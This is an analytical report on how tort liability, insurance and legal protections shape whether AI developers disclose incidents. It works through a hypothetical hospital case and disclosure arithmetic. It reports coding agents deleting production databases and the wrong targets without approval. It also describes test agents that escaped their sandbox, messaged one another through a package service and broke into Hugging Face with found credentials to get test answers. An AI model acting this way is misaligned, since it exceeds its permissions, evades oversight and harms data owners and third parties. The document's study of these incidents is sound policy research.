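# Liability and Compensation for AI Incidents and Their Effect on Sharing Safety Information

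## Legal liability and the safety information AI companies hold

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm that one caused or is legally responsible for. In the United States, courts apply it to AI developers mainly through tort law, a largely judge-made body of rules under which an injured person can sue for money. Companies that train AI models gather safety information, meaning what they know about their systems' failures, dangerous abilities, incidents, near misses and fixes. (An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its intended limits, and a near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not.) Other developers could use this information to avoid the same accident, but liability gives a company a reason to keep it private, because an injured person's lawyer could use it to win a case.

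AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by operating software on their own, have already destroyed a good deal of data. Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from the coding company Replit wiped a live database of records on more than 1,200 executives during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. The founder of the start-up PocketOS said that in April 2026 a single command from a coding agent deleted the company's production database and its backups. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported a 30-hour outage. In October, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) described the reported loss of the final cut of a Swedish reality series.

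None of these accounts involves a physical injury, the kind of harm tort law handles most readily. Suppose, then, that a hospital buys a records assistant from a software vendor, and the assistant runs on a model from a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. An administrator tells the assistant to delete three outdated test databases. It finds nothing under those names, so it picks three other databases and deletes them, including the one that holds patients' allergies. The hosting company's system applies the command to the backups as well. That night, a doctor who cannot see the allergy record gives a patient an antibiotic that nearly kills her.

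### From injury to payment

The patient's most obvious claim is negligence. She has to show that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it breached the duty by failing to take reasonable care, that the breach caused her injury, and that she suffered damage. Duty is the easiest of these to establish. As an analysis in Lawfare explains, companies owe a general duty to avoid harming the person or property of anyone they foreseeably put at risk, so it does not matter that she never signed a contract with the developer. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article by the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan, concludes that ordinary negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers at present.

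The hospital has a weaker claim than the patient. Its losses are mostly financial, consisting of staff overtime, cancelled operations and the cost of rebuilding the records. Negligence law imposes a duty to avoid purely economic loss only in narrow circumstances. Unless a court treats the erased data as damaged property, the hospital may have to rely on its contract with the vendor, subject to any limits in that contract.

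Breach is harder to prove. The patient must show that the developer failed to take a precaution a careful developer would have taken, perhaps requiring a human to confirm any deletion. Ramakrishnan thinks a plaintiff with facts this strong would usually find enough evidence, but he worries that the expense of finding it lowers the settlement she can expect and may deter her from suing. He proposes that courts let a jury infer carelessness from a clear malfunction alone. The patient would then depend much less on the developer's internal files.

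Strict liability would remove the question of breach, because it applies however careful the defendant was. Courts reserve it largely for abnormally dangerous activities and have generally refused to extend it to companies that merely sell dangerous things for others to use, so they are unlikely to apply it to a records assistant. Whether legislatures should go further is disputed. Ramakrishnan objects that a developer liable for every misuse of information about medicine doses would make its model refuse useful questions too. The economist Steven Shavell, whom he cites for the opposing view, would keep strict liability and subsidise activities that benefit outsiders. Ramakrishnan replies that a developer receiving a general subsidy would still have the same reason to block a particular answer, and that nobody is likely to administer a subsidy specific enough to remove that reason.

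Product liability, which holds makers and sellers liable for harm caused by defective products, falls between the two. Brookings describes it as a mixture of tort and contract law, and some of its rules impose strict liability. The patient could argue that an assistant that deletes databases nobody named is less safe than people can legitimately expect. But no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service.

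Under any theory of liability, she must prove causation, and here four organisations and a doctor will blame one another. The administrator gave the assistant power to delete, the vendor connected it to live records, and the host let one command reach the backups, as the host of PocketOS reportedly did. A California statute bars defendants from arguing in their defence that the AI acted autonomously. In many states, a jury would divide responsibility among the defendants by percentage.

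Damages are the money the court awards, here for treatment, lost earnings and pain. The hospital's insurer would probably pay first, up to the policy limit, and might then sue the vendor or the developer to recover what it paid. Insurers also need to know how often such incidents happen to set a premium. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) includes estimating risk for insurance among the uses of incident reports.

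Most suits settle before trial, for an amount that depends heavily on discovery, the stage at which each side can make the other hand over documents and answer questions. Through discovery, the patient can obtain the developer's safety information and use it as evidence, but the information may go no further than her lawyers. Wei and Heim note that manufacturers have obtained broad protective orders and confidential settlements that kept product defects from the public.

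### What the developer may know

In the invented case, the developer's files might contain a test in which the model deleted the wrong data, logs of the hospital session, a record of a near miss in the company's own offices, an engineer's memo urging a delay, and a draft fix. Real developers hold similar material, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the company's new models on 9 July, contains a good sample of it.

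OpenAI had tested whether the models overwrite a user's data while finishing a task. The flagship version, Sol, scored slightly below its predecessor at avoiding overwrites, but matched it on a measure that also counted finishing the task. The company had given earlier models extra cautionary instructions for these tests and in deployment, but this time it relied on training instead. It also used both models to replay past coding sessions from its staff, and an automated monitor graded the results from 0 to 4. Sol more often reached grade 3, which covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not foresee and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. OpenAI added that the absolute rates were low and advised users to supervise the agent on long tasks. One monitor summary describes an accident similar to the hospital's, on a smaller scale. A user authorised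 Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol could not find them and ran its destructive cleanup on three others, possibly losing unsaved work on one.

Within days, developers outside the company were reporting the same kind of failure. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reported complaints from Bruno Lemos, who said the model had cleared a live database, and from the investor Matt Shumer, who lost almost all the files on his Mac after giving the agent full access to it.

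In a negligence suit, a document like the system card would help both sides. It shows that the developer foresaw the danger, and a plaintiff's lawyer would certainly ask why the cautionary instructions were removed. It also shows that the developer warned its customers, though that defence is stronger against a programmer who ignored the warning than against a patient who had no reason to read it.

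A published card gives overall rates and a few summaries, which is not enough to explain a particular accident. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, set out what an investigator would need:

- activity logs, with the instructions the agent received, its written reasoning and its actions;
- the exact version of the system, with a record of recent changes;
- details of the tools it could use, including who gave it access and what errors they returned.

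Outsiders usually lack most of this information. Even when the model's written reasoning is available, it does not always reflect how the model reached its decision. Logs are also kept for a limited time. Ezell and colleagues cite Anthropic's practice of storing inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it detects a violation of its usage policies. Approved customers can arrange for no storage. A hospital might well choose that option to protect its patients' privacy, but it would then lack the best evidence of what happened in an incident involving one of them.

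### Who can use the information

The patient wants the logs and test results because they bear on breach and causation. She can also use them to work out whom to sue. Regulators, unlike her, can compare reports from several companies, audit a developer, order a correction or impose a fine. There is some evidence from data breaches that reporting to regulators changes companies' behaviour. Wei and Heim cite a study by Kesari which found that mandatory reporting to state attorneys general cut consumers' complaints of identity theft by about 10 percent on average, possibly because it deterred unsafe practices.

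Competitors have the most immediate use for a technical account, since they can check whether their own agents also substitute one target for another. They could also use it to win the hospital's business. Independent researchers can look for patterns across companies or try to reproduce the failure, if they get the model version, the settings and enough access to rerun the session. The public, including other hospitals choosing software, can avoid a product or press for a new law.

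For now, the public and most researchers rely on news coverage of AI incidents. The AI Incident Database, a volunteer-supported catalogue, documents the GPT-5.6 deletions by linking to press articles. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in an automated monitor of media reports, classes them as an incident with economic and property harm. Such records show that an incident happened and roughly how often the press reports them, but they cannot show why the agent chose the wrong database.

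### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Incident response means containing an event and recovering from it. On the night of the deletion, the developer suspends the assistant, saves the logs and helps the hospital restore what it can. Incident reporting means formally notifying a public authority after an event that meets a set definition, usually because a law requires it. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments that doesn't depend on a particular event. The developer's engineers might have described the substitution problem to their counterparts elsewhere months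 before the hospital bought the assistant.

Members of the Forum signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The hospital's accident does not clearly fit these categories. A model's tendency to delete the wrong thing is arguably a weakness in its intended functioning, but the Forum's examples of weaknesses are all deliberate attacks, such as prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. The agreement also restricts recipients to using the information for safety and security, and it has no provision for giving information to victims.

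The Frontier Model Forum argues that taking part in information sharing should not trigger a duty to report, because companies would then share less. Its members are the likely defendants in these cases and would benefit from such a rule. The argument is still plausible, because people do not volunteer mistakes to an agency that may fine them. Wei and Heim's academic review of nine safety-critical industries also supports it, finding that reporting systems rarely manage both to teach an industry about its failures and to hold companies accountable for them.

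Wei and Heim describe reporting systems along seven dimensions. Applied to the hospital case, they produce two quite different designs.

| Dimension | Voluntary channel for the developer's engineers | Compulsory report after the injury |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Safety learning | Accountability for harm |
| Who reports, and to whom | Employees, to an agency that cannot punish | The developer, to a regulator |
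| Type of incident | Safety | Safety, plus rights or security if the law covers them |
| Level of risk | Hazards, situations and near misses | Harm events |
| Enforcement | None | Penalties for failing to report |
| Anonymity of the reporter | Anonymous or confidential | Open or confidential |
| Action afterwards | Sharing of lessons | Audit, public disclosure or regulatory action |

The model's tendency to substitute targets is a hazard. It becomes a situation once the hospital gives the assistant power to delete live records. The deletion is a harm event because a patient was injured; it would have been a near miss if the backups had survived. A system that collects only harm events misses most of what could be learned. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 percent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 percent caused major harm. Voluntary channels can gather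 the harmless cases, but only if companies join. When American railways copied aviation's well-regarded confidential reporting system, 23 of about 800 companies took part.

### Four kinds of legal protection

Fear of liability is one of the most common reasons people give for not reporting. Legislators can reduce this fear in several ways, which have very different effects on the patient. Suppose the developer writes a report for a government agency, admitting that its own staff had lost data in the same way in March and that it released the model anyway.

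Confidentiality requires the agency to keep the report, or the name of whoever wrote it, from outsiders. Unless another rule prevents it, the patient can still demand the developer's copy in discovery and show it to a jury. But she has to decide whether to sue without knowing that the report exists.

Evidentiary protection keeps an incident report out of court, though usually not the underlying facts. A plaintiff's lawyers can still request the system's logs, question the engineers under oath and hire an expert to test the model. The plaintiff can prove the same case, but at greater cost. If the logs were deleted after 30 days, however, the report may be the only good account left, and excluding it in effect keeps the facts out of court too. Some laws also exempt reports from discovery. Reporters appear to want this protection. In a survey cited by Wei and Heim, 72 percent of physicians said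 they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports had it. The figure reflects stated intentions, and actual reporting may differ.

A safe harbour gives a company legal protection if it meets a specified condition. RAND's *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a summary of an expert panel, lists safe harbours among six governance tools that participants proposed. Their effect depends largely on the condition and on what the company gets for meeting it. If a statute presumes that a developer took reasonable care once it has published an accurate safety report, the patient's best course is to show that the published version left out the March losses. If she cannot, she may fail to prove breach, even with overwhelming proof of causation and damage.

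Immunity bars her claim against the developer. A court would normally dismiss it before discovery began, so she would neither collect from the company nor see its files. She could still sue the hospital, the vendor and the host, unless the statute covered them too. A narrower immunity might bar only lawsuits over the act of sharing, such as a rival's complaint that the developers had colluded. Her claim would then survive, and she could use the report as evidence unless another rule excluded it.

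## How the prospect of paying damages changes what a company discloses

Proposals to protect incident reports assume that companies keep quiet about failures because they fear lawsuits. Some people who study AI incidents agree, while others think liability gives careful developers good reason to keep records and share them.

### The dispute over lawsuits and silence

In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026), who founded the AI Incident Database, recalls expecting companies and governments to keep their own incident catalogues and exchange records with his. After eight years this has not happened as he hoped, and he largely blames tort law. Plaintiffs must show harm to win damages, and an incident catalogue is a list of harms that their lawyers could obtain in discovery. He adds that companies do collect bug reports and user complaints, which serve some of the same purposes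 without describing anything as a harm.

Like the GPT-5.6 system card, an internal record can help prove that the developer foresaw the danger. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal analysis of responsibility for AI systems, compares AI safety logs to the internal risk assessments that plaintiffs have used against manufacturers, and argues that a developer with such logs has a duty to act on them. The hospital's developer might therefore have faced less legal risk if nobody had written up its own data losses in March.

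Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) write in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that after an accident, companies and their insurers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers and bury the findings of an investigation to avoid creating evidence of negligence. The group, which includes staff from several insurers, points to evidence of this in cyber insurance and expects the same with AI. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists liability exposure, antitrust law and contracts among the legal barriers to sharing. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, said that reporting could lead to litigation and that a reporting policy with this effect would be hard to enact.

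Caroline Jeanmarie, interviewed for the same article, disagrees. She works for the Future Society, a nonprofit that wants a national AI incident database, and she thinks a well-designed reporting system reduces the risk of litigation. A company in court must show that it acted reasonably, and it has documents to prove this if it took part in safety monitoring, learned from other companies' incidents and improved its product. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) likewise argue that thorough documentation reduces liability for responsible developers. They rely partly on Decker and Rauhut's research on nuclear security. Decker and Rauhut worked with judges, attorneys and insurers and found that good governance records can reduce liability and make insurance easier to get.

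A company has two further reasons to disclose a danger. A warning may prevent another accident and another lawsuit. And a jury that learns the company hid a known danger may award punitive damages on top of compensation, to punish the company.

The two sides seem to have different companies in mind. Jeanmarie's has learned from its incidents and fixed its product, while McGregor's has documented a harm and may not have a fix. The same evidence would help the first company and hurt the second. Companies cannot always tell in advance which they will resemble, since an engineer's memo urging a delay makes a company look diligent if it waited and reckless if it did not.

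Neither camp has measured the effect in AI. McGregor's main evidence is that companies have not shared much, which could have other causes. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), a study of India, lists companies' fear for their reputation separately from the legal barriers to reporting. The research that Kierans and colleagues cite comes from an industry far more heavily regulated than AI. Medicine offers better evidence, since hospitals have tried several ways of admitting errors.

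### A rule for when to disclose

Suppose a developer has found the flaw behind an accident and must decide whether to reveal it. If it cares only about money, it will disclose when

r·h + c − b < q·m·h

The left side is the expected cost of disclosure, and the right side is the expected cost of concealment. The letters have these meanings:

- h is the damages the company would owe for the accident.
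- r is the chance of paying them after disclosure.
- c is the cost to the company's reputation.
- b is the loss the company avoids by warning others, for instance lawsuits from customers who would otherwise have the same accident.
- q is the chance that concealed evidence comes out and leads to payment.
- m is the multiplier for concealment, reflecting punitive damages or a less forgiving jury.

Multiplying a payment by its probability is standard in the economics of law. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) gives the example of a 10 percent chance of owing $100,000, which someone indifferent to risk would treat the same as a certain bill of $10,000.

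In an invented example, damages are $100 million, the chance of paying after disclosure is 0.6, the reputational cost is $10 million, and a warning avoids $5 million of losses. The chance that concealed evidence emerges and leads to payment is 0.3, and the multiplier on damages is 1.5. The expected cost of disclosure is 0.6 × 100 + 10 − 5 = $65 million, and the expected cost of concealment is 0.3 × 1.5 × 100 = $45 million, so the company conceals.

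| Situation | Cost of disclosure ($ million) | Cost of concealment ($ million) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 65 | 45 | Conceal |
| r falls to 0.35 | 40 | 45 | Disclose |
| q rises to 0.5 | 65 | 75 | Disclose |
| q rises to 0.5, but the company can pay at most $100 million in damages | 65 | 50 | Conceal |
| Immunity whether or not it discloses (r and q both 0) | 5 | 0 | Conceal |

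With the other numbers fixed, the company switches to disclosure once r falls below 0.40 or q rises above about 0.43. Legislators can lower r by protecting reports, or raise q through audits, whistleblower laws and broad discovery. Raising m also works, but only against a company with enough money to pay, since a start-up that would go bankrupt at $100 million is no worse off with a verdict of $150 million.

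The last row of the table shows a problem with unconditional immunity. It removes the damages a company risks by disclosing as well as those it risks by concealing, so the company weighs only the harm to its reputation against the benefit of a warning. In this example it still conceals. A protection that applies only to companies that disclose would lower r and leave q unchanged. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a safe harbour like this, which reduces penalties for companies that find violations through systematic audits, disclose them promptly and correct them. The safe harbour excludes bad faith and certain serious cases. Trout and colleagues also oppose blanket immunity in exchange for certification, though mainly because it would displace liability insurance.

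The value of b is usually much smaller than the value of the warning to everyone else. Suppose warning other developers would spare their customers $40 million of harm. The company gains nothing from that, so it leaves the $40 million out of its calculation. If it counted the $40 million, the cost of disclosure would fall from $65 million to $25 million and the company would disclose the problem. Concealment can therefore profit the developer even when it leaves society worse off.

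The size of the harm also affects disclosure. With r at 0.35, the company discloses an accident that would cost it $100 million but hides one that would cost it $30 million, because disclosing the smaller accident costs 10.5 + 10 − 5 = $15.5 million and concealing it costs $13.5 million. This assumes that the reputational cost is the same for both, although a smaller accident would probably hurt the company's reputation less. For a near miss, damages are zero, so the company keeps quiet whenever c is larger than b. It may also worry that the record of a near miss will help a plaintiff after a later accident.

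*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI, although mature high-risk industries have such systems. The rule is one possible explanation. Another is that AI is a young industry that has not yet agreed on what counts as an incident.

The rule treats disclosure as a single decision, but a company can tell a few competitors in confidence, notify a regulator or publish, and r, c and b differ for each option. The rule also ignores attitudes to risk. In the starting example, concealment carries a 30 percent chance of losing $150 million. Its possible outcomes vary more than those of disclosure, so a cautious company would lean further towards disclosure than the averages imply. An executive who expects to leave before the evidence comes out might lean towards concealment.

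Lawsuits help keep q above zero. Hemel (2016), in *Tort Law as a Public Good*, argues that the tort system produces socially valuable information about how to avoid accidents, partly because the two sides are adversaries. A lawyer who stands to gain from finding a hidden memo will look for it. McGregor's own advice would make that search harder, because he recommends that in-house lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements in a way that does not increase liability. This could make a company's products safer, but its competitors would learn nothing from the incidents.

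### Whether the company looks for the flaw

A company can only disclose flaws it knows about, and liability also affects how hard it looks for them. If a company is more likely to owe damages for a danger it knew about, it may save money by not testing for that danger.

The standard economic treatment is Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992). According to Bajtelsmit and Thistle's summary in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (2014), strict liability leads companies to gather the socially best amount of information. Under negligence, the outcome depends on the details of the rule, including whether a company's decision to become informed affects its liability.

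Another invented example shows why. A developer does not know how dangerous its records assistant is. There is a 25 percent chance that an accident would cause $200 million of harm and a 75 percent chance that it would cause $20 million. In both cases, the chance of an accident is 20 percent, and safeguards costing $12 million would reduce it to 5 percent. A test would reveal how much harm an accident would cause.

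The safeguards prevent 0.15 × 200 = $30 million of expected harm if the assistant is dangerous, but only $3 million if it is not. Without the test, the average is $9.75 million, which is less than the safeguards cost, so it makes sense to leave them out. With the test, the developer can install them only when the assistant is dangerous, which yields a net gain of $18 million one time in four. The test is therefore worth $4.5 million to society. Its value to the developer, before subtracting the cost of running it, depends on the law.

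| Liability rule | Value of the test to the developer |
|---|---|
| Strict liability, with payment for all harm | $4.5 million |
| Strict liability, with payment for only 30 percent of harm | Nothing |
| Negligence, judged by what the developer knew | −$3 million |
| Negligence, judged by the actual danger | $7 million |

Under full strict liability, the developer pays for all the harm, so its interests match society's. If victims collect for only 30 percent of the harm, the safeguards save the developer at most $9 million in damages, which is less than they cost. The developer would not install them whatever the test found, so the test is useless to it.

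If courts judge a developer by what it knew, it owes nothing if it doesn't test. Testing brings a one-in-four chance of having to spend $12 million on safeguards or face a negligence claim, so it makes the developer $3 million worse off on average. If courts instead judge the developer by the actual danger, not testing exposes it to 0.25 × 0.2 × $200 million = $10 million in expected damages. Testing and installing safeguards where necessary costs $3 million on average, so the developer is $7 million better off if it tests.

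Under a negligence rule, a safety test can be worth more to a developer than to society, because a developer that meets the standard of care leaves victims to bear the losses from accidents that still happen. For a similar reason, Kaplow and Shavell, in a 1992 article that Bajtelsmit and Thistle discuss, thought negligence gives people too much incentive to gather information.

American courts do not always accept ignorance as an excuse. In a 1932 case that Kierans and colleagues recount, a court faulted a tugboat's operator for sailing without a working radio receiver, even though this was common practice. *Operational Agency* argues that an AI developer is in a weaker position than the operator, because the developer already has warnings in its logs, while the operator never received the weather warnings. A developer that never ran a relevant test is in a position closer to the operator's.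 The plaintiff would have to show which test a careful company would have run and what it would have found, which may be difficult if nobody has run it.

Insurance can also discourage a company from learning how dangerous its product is. In Bajtelsmit and Thistle's model, companies that dislike risk will choose to learn about it if no insurance is available. With insurance, an uninformed company can buy protection at an average price, while one that learns its product is dangerous has to pay more. The company may therefore prefer not to find out, even though knowing would let it take better precautions. The effect is probably weaker in practice, since insurers can raise the premium at the yearly renewal if the company has a bad claims record.

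### When buyers treat silence as bad news

In a well-known argument, economists reason that a company that has run a test cannot hide a bad result, because buyers will draw conclusions from its silence. For example, three developers' assistants might cause expected harm of $2, $5 and $8 per customer, and buyers know that each developer knows its own figure. If nobody publishes, buyers assume the average, which is $5. The safest developer then publishes so that it can charge more. The average for the two silent companies is now $6.50, so the middle one publishes too. Only the worst remains silent, and buyers can infer that its figure is $8.

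*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) attributes this process, called unraveling, to a 1981 model by Grossman, and shows that it can fail when some companies have not run a test. Suppose the example also included three untested developers with an average harm of $5. After the two better results came out, the silent group would consist of these three companies and the one at $8, for an average of $5.75. The worst developer would then gain by keeping quiet, because buyers could not distinguish it from those that never tested.

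Developers that have not tested their systems would like to prove that they are not withholding results. Polinsky and Shavell assume that no private auditor could certify this, although a government can issue subpoenas and question people under oath.

Regular safety reports make it harder for a developer to pretend it hasn't run a test. OpenAI published results on data deletion for its GPT-5.6 models, so customers might reasonably be suspicious if the next system card omitted such results. They would have much less reason to be suspicious if it omitted a test that no developer has ever reported.

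The argument for unraveling also assumes that publishing a fairly good result carries no penalty. If plaintiffs can use any admitted flaw against a developer, developers with minor problems may stay silent too. And the hospital's patient never chose the software, so even buyers who always assumed the worst about silence would protect her only if the hospital cared enough about her safety.

A law could instead require developers to publish whatever they find. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, buyers then get better information from the tests that companies run, but companies run fewer tests because they can no longer hide bad results. Under voluntary disclosure, companies run more tests but buyers see only the favourable results, so either system can be better overall. *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) used a different model and concluded that mandatory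 disclosure is socially desirable for sellers and that voluntary disclosure leads them to gather too much information.

Polinsky and Shavell get the same mixed result under negligence. Under strict liability, they find that mandating disclosure makes no difference, because buyers are fully compensated and so have no reason to care about the risk. This changes if buyers can take precautions. A hospital that knew about the deletion problem could keep a separate copy of its allergy records. A developer that had to pay for any accident would want the hospital to do this, so it would have reason to reveal even bad results. In the disclosure rule, b represents this incentive.

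These results do not disprove McGregor's argument, because the model leaves out the effect he describes. In the model, companies always meet the legal standard of care and never lose a negligence case, so a disclosure cannot give a plaintiff the evidence to win.

### Strict rules and clear rules

Many people want clearer AI liability rules, so that a company can predict when it will have to pay damages. This is separate from wanting stricter rules, which would make a company pay more often, though the two often appear together in policy debates. *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), from NTIA, a US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, reported that organisations that sent it comments saw a need for more clarity. Google DeepMind asked policymakers to clarify who is liable for misuse. Commenting on who should bear the cost, Anthropic warned that holding model developers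 solely responsible for all potential harms could hinder progress.

Uncertainty can delay disclosure even when the average risk is acceptable. If the starting numbers still apply but the courts have not decided how to treat voluntary reports, the chance of paying after disclosure might be 0.1 or 0.6, with equal probability. At the average of 0.35, the company prefers to disclose, because disclosing costs $40 million and not disclosing costs $45 million.

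Suppose a court will settle the question next year, with either ruling equally likely. Disclosure will cost the company $15 million if the ruling is favourable; otherwise, it can conceal for $45 million. Waiting costs $30 million on average, which is better than disclosing now. This assumes that nobody else gets hurt in the meantime and that a late report does not count as concealment. Company lawyers may be even more cautious and plan for the worse ruling from the start.

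The ruling would end the uncertainty but would not necessarily lead to disclosure. If the court settled on 0.6, the company would know that disclosure costs $65 million and would conceal the incident more confidently. Companies may also treat early cases as guidance, and lawsuits followed OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in. A statute that clarifies the law will encourage reports only if the resulting chance of paying is low enough compared with the cost of getting caught.

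Strict liability can encourage either disclosure or concealment, because it raises the chance of paying after both disclosure (r) and concealment (q). A hospital whose database has vanished knows that something went wrong and whose software it was using, so strict liability might raise r to 0.9 and q to 0.8. Disclosure would then cost $95 million and concealment $120 million, giving the company little reason to hide what it knows. Suppose instead that the assistant had made small errors in the records of thousands of patients, few of whom would ever connect an illness to the software. Strict liability would still raise r to 0.9, but q might stay at 0.3, and the company would save $50 million by concealing the flaw.

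Trout and colleagues discuss strict liability for certain catastrophic harms, partly because it would shift insurers' attention from legal risk to the technology itself. It might also encourage companies to be more open, since a catastrophe would almost certainly lead to an investigation. Strict liability for small, scattered harms could make companies more secretive if there is no independent way to detect those harms.

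## OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in and the lawsuits that followed

In July 2026, OpenAI faced a decision like the one in the disclosure rule, except that the victim had already gone public. OpenAI's agents had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI admitted this two days after it detected the agents' activity, and later published more than any AI law clearly required. By mid-November it faced two lawsuits centred on the break-in, both drawing on its disclosures.

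### The break-in and the earlier warnings

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could attack software. In the test, an agent has to exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden answer. The company had switched off the safeguards that stop its public models from hacking, to see the tested models' full ability. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was supposed to have no outside access except to an internal service for installing software packages.

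OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that agents rarely gave up on them. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that the experts who built the test had wondered whether a few tasks were solvable. Agents used the package service to leave messages for one another, and on 8 July they reached the internet through it. Several inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers. Between 11 and 13 July, they used previously unreported software flaws and login credentials they had found online to enter its systems, where they ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

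Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, before anyone had connected it to OpenAI. It later said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). At OpenAI, a security alert flagged unusual activity on 19 July, and investigators linked it to Hugging Face the next day. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible, naming GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model.

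OpenAI's technical report, which followed on 26 August, revealed that staff had seen signs of trouble much earlier.

| Event | Date | Public by |
|---|---|---|
| A team at OpenAI sees an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet | Late May | 26 August |
| Staff trace a security alert to an ExploitGym test and let the test continue | 27 June | 26 August |
| OpenAI takes the compromised package service offline | 5 July | 26 August |
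| Agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July |
| OpenAI detects the activity and links it to Hugging Face | 19–20 July | 21 July |

After the shutdown on 5 July, OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. A day later, the agents were back on the internet. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. It also says the leaders handling the July shutdown did not know about the message board or its significance, although another team had noticed it in May. The first failure to share safety information therefore happened inside the company, and fear of lawsuits does not obviously explain it.

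OpenAI reported the software flaw sooner. It told JFrog, the maker of the package service, on 6 July, more than two weeks before the public learned that agents had been breaking out of their sandboxes. Software companies have well-established routines for reporting flaws to suppliers, but nothing as settled for telling others how an agent behaved. In May, agents in an unrelated training run had also used six exposed credentials to set up a small relay on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July break-in, but a prompt warning might have led Hugging Face to look harder for exposed credentials.

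### Why the law arguably required no report

Only California's law on reporting frontier AI incidents was in force in July, but New York and Illinois had passed laws that define a reportable incident in the same way. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of the four categories of reportable incident require actual harm, such as bodily injury, and the break-in injured nobody. The fourth covers a model that, outside a test designed to produce this behaviour, deceives its developer to escape control in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

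Arnold and Llerena doubt that the break-in met all of these conditions. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or they may just have tried every available route to the answers. The increase in risk is even harder to show, because the hack caused limited financial harm, far less than the mass injury or destruction the statute describes.

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena find this less clear. ExploitGym's designers wanted agents to hack a practice target in a controlled setting, so an attack on a real company arguably falls outside the exclusion.

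Even if the law did apply, it required little of OpenAI. A developer must notify the state's emergency office, not the public, within 15 days, and the notice needs little more than a date and a short summary. OpenAI's technical report is more than 30 pages long, so the company must have had other reasons for publishing most of it.

### What OpenAI and its competitors published

OpenAI's first announcement was brief, and the company added details over the following week. On 28 July it disclosed that the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. Arnold and Llerena's July article listed what outsiders still needed to know, including how OpenAI had detected the breach, how long that took, and whether it had seen anything similar before. The August report answers all three questions, though the last answer was bound to hurt the company. The same day,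 Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that the report quotes almost none of the reasoning of OpenAI's models or employees, and called it corporate (Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*). The company's shorter summary does quote the models, including a fragment in which an agent describes the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized". Omitting the employees' reasoning is more serious, because whether a careful developer would have stopped the test on 27 June depends largely on what the staff on call understood that day. A plaintiff would probably need discovery to find that out.

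OpenAI also let in outside investigators. Redwood Research's chief scientist and two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days for Redwood's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text. The investigation is therefore a useful check on the company's account of the agents, but it covers only 26 June to 13 July, which leaves out the warnings in May and OpenAI's response after it detected the intrusion.

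METR has since asked for much more, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It proposes that outsiders try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. A company worried about lawsuits might hesitate to allow one, because the findings about cause would be close to what a plaintiff has to prove.

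Anthropic then disclosed that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three further breaches. According to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, Meta also said that its AI systems had misbehaved in a similar way.

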